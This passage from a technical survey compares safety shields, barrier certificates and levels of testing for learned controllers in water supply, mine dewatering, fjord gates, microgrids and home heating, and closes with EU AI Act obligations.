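More data reduce random errors but not systematic ones. Suppose the flow meter at the tank's outlet reads 3 m³/h too high. That much of the leak then appears to go to consumers, and the measured leak averages 2 m³/h instead of 5. After four measurements, the bound is 6.75 m³/h, which is still correct because the margin for random error is large. After a hundred, the margin has shrunk and the bound is 2.95 m³/h, which is below the true leak. The shield is then unsafe, because it permits a supply of 32 m³/h at 1.5 m and the level can fall to 0.95 m.

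Independence is also easy to lose. If the level reading at the end of one hour also serves as the first reading of the next, one sensor error affects two measurements. The engineer can take separate readings, but a slowly drifting sensor would still produce related errors.

The leak may also grow after the controller has measured it. If the model treats the leak as a constant, its bound can only tighten, so the shield would keep using an outdated bound. The engineer can instead model the leak as a function of time that grows by at most, say, 0.1 m³/h per day. A bound of 5.95 m³/h then loosens to the maximum of 10 m³/h in about 40 days unless the controller measures again.

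Repeating the estimate every month for 20 years divides the safety budget among 240 estimates. With a hundred measurements per estimate, this raises the margin for random error only from 0.95 to about 1.15 m³/h, so regular measurement reduces the town's supply very little. But if the crack suddenly widens, the leak can grow faster than assumed, and the controller then depends on the model monitor to detect the change in time.

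## Tests on industrial models, real-time simulators and rigs

Engineers can find out what a model leaves out by testing the controller on something closer to the real plant. Researchers have tested learning controllers for water, power and heating at five levels of realism:

| Level | What the controller runs | What a test can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Textbook or benchmark model | Equations with assumed values | Whether the method works at all |
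| Model based on operating data | Equations with values or inputs recorded at a real plant | Whether savings survive realistic demand, weather and prices |
| Real-time simulator | A detailed model that keeps pace with the clock | Delays in computing and communication |
| Laboratory rig | Real pumps, pipes and sensors on a small scale | Physical effects missing from the equations |
| Live operation | The plant itself | Wear, changing seasons and the behaviour of users |

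More realistic tests do not always come with stronger guarantees. The Münster water studies combine a proof with statistical model checking, but they use a textbook model of a water supply.

### Rules that supervise a pump scheduler

*Neuro-Symbolic Pump Scheduling for Safe and Cost-efficient Water Distribution Networks* (Islam, Yao and colleagues, 2026) tests its system on D-Town, a benchmark model of a small city's water supply with 400 junctions, 11 pumps and 7 tanks. Every hour, a trained neural network switches each of five pump groups on or off to keep the tanks between 20% and 80% full at a low electricity cost.

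A separate program checks each action against written rules before the simulator carries it out:

1. If a tank is outside its range, the program corrects the pumps.
2. If current trends would soon take a tank outside its range, it intervenes early.
3. Otherwise it may adjust the pumps to demand, for example by pumping more when demand is high.
4. If no rule applies, it accepts the network's action.

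The program works like a correcting shield, but no proof shows that its rules keep the tanks in range. In one simulated week, the six tanks that the pumps affect were within range 85% of the time with the rules and 76% without them. Tank 3 improved from 64% to 94%, while Tank 6 fell from 98% to 83%. Tanks 6 and 7 share a pump group, and the rules use only the level of Tank 7. An attempt to prove that every tank stays in range would have exposed this gap.

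The average cost rose from 0.168 to 0.218 on a nonlinear normalised scale, so these figures do not give the percentage increase in the electricity bill.

Islam and colleagues also compared 1,008 hourly tank readings from each controller. Violations fell from 24% of the readings to 15%, and in a statistical test the probability of such a difference arising by chance was about 3 in 10 million. But the test assumes that the readings are independent, and they come from connected tanks in consecutive hours of a single week. The evidence is therefore much weaker than that probability would normally imply, and the researchers call their results preliminary.

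### Pumping water out of a mine

Groundwater flows into a mine whether or not the pumps are running, so stopping them is not a safe fallback. In *Efficient Multi-level Mine Dewatering Using UPPAAL Stratego*, Naeem, Seceleanu and colleagues (2026) studied an industrial case in simulation, which is closest to the second level. They built a threshold controller as a baseline, then trained a learner on inflow forecasts and the next day's electricity prices to minimise pumping costs while limiting how often the pumps switch.

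A shield filters the learner's actions, so the reward needs no safety penalty and can be based on cost and switching. Naeem and colleagues prove that, for one kind of objective, which they call monotonicity, the shield is maximally permissive, meaning it blocks only actions that would violate the safety objective.

A maximally permissive shield blocks only what its objective requires, but it can still block harmless actions if that objective is too strict. Suppose the objective for the MathWorks tank is that the level must never rise while it is at or above 6 m. On a quiet night at 6.0 m, the shield would have to block even a single pump, although one pump would raise the level to only 6.8 m in 12 minutes, which is below the 7 m limit and permitted by the threshold contract.

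In the simulations, the learned controller used up to 40% less energy than the threshold controller and operated safely in every scenario. Moving pumping to cheaper hours can't explain the energy saving, because it lowers the bill without changing the energy needed to lift a cubic metre of water. The saving must come from something else, such as running the pumps more efficiently or leaving a different amount of water in the reservoirs at the end. In a fair comparison, both controllers would start and end with the same amount of stored water.

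### Gates between a fjord and the sea

Ringkøbing Fjord on the Danish west coast covers 290 km² and connects to the North Sea through 14 gates. Operators currently decide when to open them. In *Safe and Near-Optimal Gate Control*, Kristjansen, Larsen and colleagues (2026) trained controllers on a model that uses a flow equation from the Danish Coastal Authority, measured stream flows, and historical records of wind and sea level. The study is therefore at the second level.

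The controller opens no gate, one gate or all 14, and can change its choice every ten minutes. Three safety rules apply:

- The fjord's level must stay between 0 and 0.25 m above a reference height.
- Seawater may enter through all the gates only when the wind is at least 8 m/s, because the wind mixes it with the fresh water.
- All gates must close when the two water levels differ by more than 1 m, since the force could damage them.

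The model enforces the second and third rules directly, but the learner only receives a penalty for breaking the first. UPPAAL Stratego can also learn within a safe strategy, as *Learning Safe and Optimal Control Strategies for Storm Water Detention Ponds* (2021) describes, but Kristjansen and colleagues leave a shield for the fjord to future work.

Weather forecasts cover three days and change every six hours. The controller is meant to learn a new strategy after each update, which takes about an hour. The researchers compared learned controllers with a fixed baseline, based on the authority's guidelines, over three periods of three days from 2018:

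| Sea level | Time in range, baseline | Time in range, learned | Range of levels, baseline (m) | Gate operations, baseline | Gate operations, learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 63.2% | 100% | −0.001 to 0.073 | 26 | 40 |
| Low | 82.0% | 100% | −0.002 to 0.147 | 36 | 37 |
| High | 76.9% | 100% | 0.055 to 0.270 | 26 | 32 |

The violations behind the baseline's 63.2% were small, because the fjord was never more than about a millimetre too low in that period. The baseline keeps draining the fjord until the level reaches the lower limit, so it can overshoot. In November the streams raise the level by only about 0.8 mm an hour, so a deficit of one millimetre can last more than an hour. A baseline that stopped draining at 1 cm would probably have avoided most of these violations. The high-water period is better evidence for learning, because the baseline let the fjord rise 2 cm above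 its upper limit, while the learned controller kept it at least 7 cm below that limit.

During training, the learned controllers' forecast was the recorded sea level with an error of at most half a centimetre, which is more accurate than a real three-day forecast would be. The researchers simulated each case 100 times, but only the arrival of boats varied between runs. The 100% therefore applies only to three stretches of weather and can't show how often the fjord stays in range in general.

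The researchers also varied the size of the penalty, training 900 more controllers with safety weights from 10 to 1,000,000. The worst controller was outside the range by a few millimetres for about 0.55% of the time, or 24 minutes in three days. Almost all the violations occurred with weights below 1,000. With larger weights, boats tended to wait longer for the gates to close.

A shield for the fjord would have to keep spare capacity for periods when the sea is too high for the fjord to drain. In November, the streams raise the fjord by about 2 cm a day, so if the gates might have to stay closed for three days, the level must be no higher than about 0.19 m beforehand. This calculation uses average stream flow, so a proof would need a larger margin for heavy rain.

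The model also treats the fjord's surface as flat. In strong wind, water-level readings at different places can differ by 70 cm, almost three times the height of the safe range. A proof based on a single water level would not cover such days.

### Records from a waterworks and an apartment building

*The Pump Scheduling Problem*, which provides the testbed with three years of data, describes a facility with four fixed-speed pumps and two tanks that together hold 16,000 m³. The operators usually run one pump at a time. They fill the tanks before peak demand and then let the level fall so that the water stays fresh. They also keep at least 3 m of water in the 10 m tanks for unexpected events.

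Hydraulic specialists validated the simulator, which needs recorded demand as input. A learner in the testbed chooses a pump once a minute and receives penalties for a low tank, frequent switching and poor water exchange. The testbed belongs to the second level and provides no safety proof or statistical guarantee.

Ordinary exploration suits pumps badly. If 2% of the choices are random, as in the MathWorks example, the learner makes about 29 random choices a day, whereas the operators generally use each pump at most once a day. An alternative is offline learning, which trains on the recorded data without controlling the plant. *The Pump Scheduling Problem* reports that earlier work with this method produced policies that outperformed the operators.

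The records could also help to test the assumptions of a proof. Suppose a proof assumes an upper bound on demand, and demand never exceeded it in the three years. If breaches of the bound occur independently at a constant rate, we can conclude with 95% confidence only that they happen less than about once a year on average. Even 1.6 million one-minute records are weak evidence about rare events, so the plant would still need an outlet valve or a monitor.

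Hasrat, Andersen and colleagues, in *Towards Model-Driven Heat Pump Control in a Multi-Story Building*, fitted a model to a year of data from six occupied apartments in northern Denmark. Their controller, built with UPPAAL Stratego, uses weather forecasts and electricity prices to decide when to run a shared heat pump. They report 43% lower energy costs than with the building's existing control, with similar comfort. They recommend re-estimating the model regularly because a building's thermal behaviour changes over time.

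### A microgrid in real time

Damare, Roy and colleagues (2022) reached the third level in *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture with Application to Microgrids*. They used RTDS, an industry-standard simulator for power systems, to control the voltage of a solar installation. The voltage has to stay within 3% of 0.48 kV, and the controller acts every 3.2 milliseconds.

A neural network normally controls the voltage, and a conventional controller serves as a backup. Damare and colleagues prove the backup safe with a barrier certificate, a function B of the state that is negative in every unsafe state. While the backup is in control, B must satisfy

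dB/dt + σ(B) ≥ 0,

where σ is an increasing function with σ(0) = 0. If B falls to zero, the inequality prevents it from decreasing further. The system therefore never reaches an unsafe state if the backup takes over while B is positive.

Before each action of the network, a switch estimates the value of B one control period later. Let B̂ be the estimate and λ its largest possible error. The backup takes over if

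B̂ − λ ≤ 0,

or if the state is so close to its operating limits that the bound λ might not hold. The estimate comes from a polynomial, so the switch does not have to calculate every state the microgrid could reach.

To test whether the switch intervenes too early, the researchers used a deliberately bad controller that kept raising the voltage. The backup took over after 127.4 steps on average, about nine milliseconds before the voltage would have crossed its limit at 130.2 steps.

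The trained network reached the target voltage about 30% faster than the backup in three versions of the microgrid, each tested in 100 ten-second runs. The switch never intervened in these tests, probably because training had penalised the network 1,000 points for every action that would have triggered it. Without the proof, 100 safe runs would show only that a violation occurs in fewer than about 3% of such runs, at 95% confidence.

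#### Attacks, delays and disconnections

The researchers also searched for states in which the network would choose a dangerous action. An attack algorithm started from 100,000 states for each of the three versions of the microgrid and found eight, six and five such cases, so few that ordinary testing could easily miss them. All caused a violation when the network was in control alone, and none did when the switch was active.

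In these tests, the microgrid started in the dangerous state, so the switch presumably received the true measurements. If an attacker falsified those measurements, the switch might not react in time, and the proof would not apply.

Running in real time revealed a delay that a slower simulation could have hidden. The network ran on an off-campus computer, and a round trip took 4.34 milliseconds, including the calculation. This was longer than the control period, so every action arrived one period late. The switch ran inside the simulator and could compare the late action with the current state, so the delay should not have made the microgrid unsafe.

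The proof uses a simpler model than the RTDS one. In 100 comparisons for each version, the two models' voltages differed by at most 0.21%. The proof does not treat this small difference as a disturbance, so it does not strictly cover the RTDS model.

Some tests disconnected the diesel generator, or the generator and the battery, while the microgrid was running. The network kept the voltage close to its target. Each version of the microgrid has its own barrier certificate, so the evidence for safety during a disconnection comes from these runs, not the proof.

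### Pumps and pipes in a laboratory

*Safe Reinforcement Learning Control for Water Distribution Networks* (Ledesma, 2022), a doctoral thesis at Aalborg University, describes fourth-level tests of a learning controller on a small network with real pumps and an elevated reservoir. Researchers can rearrange the laboratory's modules into different networks and reproduce leaks and interruptions without affecting a town.

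The controller learns from measurements how to manage water pressure, without a detailed model of the network, which many small utilities can't afford to build and maintain. Lower pressure can reduce leaks and burst pipes. The learned policy is a linear formula, so engineers can inspect it more easily than a large neural network.

Learning from measurements works badly if the data contain too little variation. If a pump runs at the same speed all week, the records do not show how pressure would respond to another speed. The controller has to try other speeds, but some of them may be unsafe. Ledesma therefore adds a supervisor that predicts the effect of each action and overrules any action predicted to break a limit.

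*Safe Reinforcement Learning Control for Water Distribution Networks* (2021), an earlier conference paper with the same title, describes the supervisor's model. The model is linear, covers only the basic behaviour of the network and does not need exact dimensions. This makes it practical for a small utility, but its predictions are approximate and do not prove that the network will stay within its safety limits. To prove that, an engineer would have to bound the difference between the model and the rig and tighten the limits by that bound. For instance, if the predicted reservoir level could be wrong by 0.2 m, the supervisor would have to keep the prediction at least 0.2 m inside each limit.

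### A heat pump in an occupied house

Heating control has reached the fifth level. *Comparative Field Deployment of Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control* (2025) reports tests in an occupied house in West Lafayette, Indiana. A learned controller and a controller that plans ahead with a model each ran the heat pump for a separate month. The learned controller used 22% less energy than the existing controller, and the planning controller used 20% less. The learned controller left the occupants slightly less comfortable, and the planning controller performed better once the results were adjusted for comfort.

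A difference of two percentage points between single months in one house is too small to rank the two methods. The result shows that a learned controller can save energy in ordinary use, but it provides little evidence about safety in a water network, where a mistake could flood a building or cut off a town's water.

### Which results come with proofs or statistical guarantees

The table separates proofs from evidence based on runs. The Münster entry combines the results of the group's water studies.

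| Case | Level | Proof | Evidence from runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Münster water supply | Textbook model | Safety for every learner that obeys the contract | Statistical guarantee for performance |
| D-Town with rules | Benchmark model | None | One simulated week |
| Mine | Industrial case in simulation | Maximally permissive shield | Simulated scenarios |
| Fjord | Operating data | None | Three periods of three days |
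| Waterworks testbed | Operating data | None | Records of human operation |
| Apartment building | Fitted to operating data | None for safety | Comparison with existing control |
| Microgrid | Real-time simulator | Safety of the backup and the switch | Averages over 100 runs |
| Aalborg water network | Laboratory rig | None | Simulations and laboratory tests |
| House in Indiana | Live operation | None for safety | One month for each controller |

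No published live deployment appears to combine a safety proof with statistical model checking. The case that has both uses a textbook model, and the cases with real equipment rely mainly on measurements.

A utility could narrow this gap by running a shielded controller in shadow mode, where it would receive live measurements and propose actions while the operators stayed in charge. At the fjord, this would produce 144 proposals a day. Engineers could check how often the shield permits no action and whether the water level follows the model's predictions. But shadow mode cannot show what would have happened if the plant had carried out the proposals.

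### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act (2024) classifies an AI system as high-risk if it is a safety component in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. A safety component is one that performs a safety function or whose failure endangers people or property. This category does not explicitly include flood gates or mine drainage, although other parts of the Act could apply to them.

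Whether a cost-saving pump scheduler counts as a safety component depends on the design. If its mistakes could empty a town's tank, it probably does. If a separate shield has been proved to prevent every dangerous action, the company could argue that the scheduler is not a safety component, but a regulator might disagree.

Under the Act, the provider of a high-risk system must manage risks throughout the system's life, use suitable data, keep technical documentation and make the system record events automatically. People must be able to oversee the system, and it must be accurate, robust and secure enough for its purpose. The Act requires neither a formal proof nor statistical model checking, but a provider could use both as evidence. A system may keep learning after its assessment without a new one if the provider specified the possible changes in advance. A proved contract could help define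 those changes, but the provider would also have to say how performance may change.

These high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law postponed them, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026). They now start on 2 December 2027 for safety components in these supply networks.
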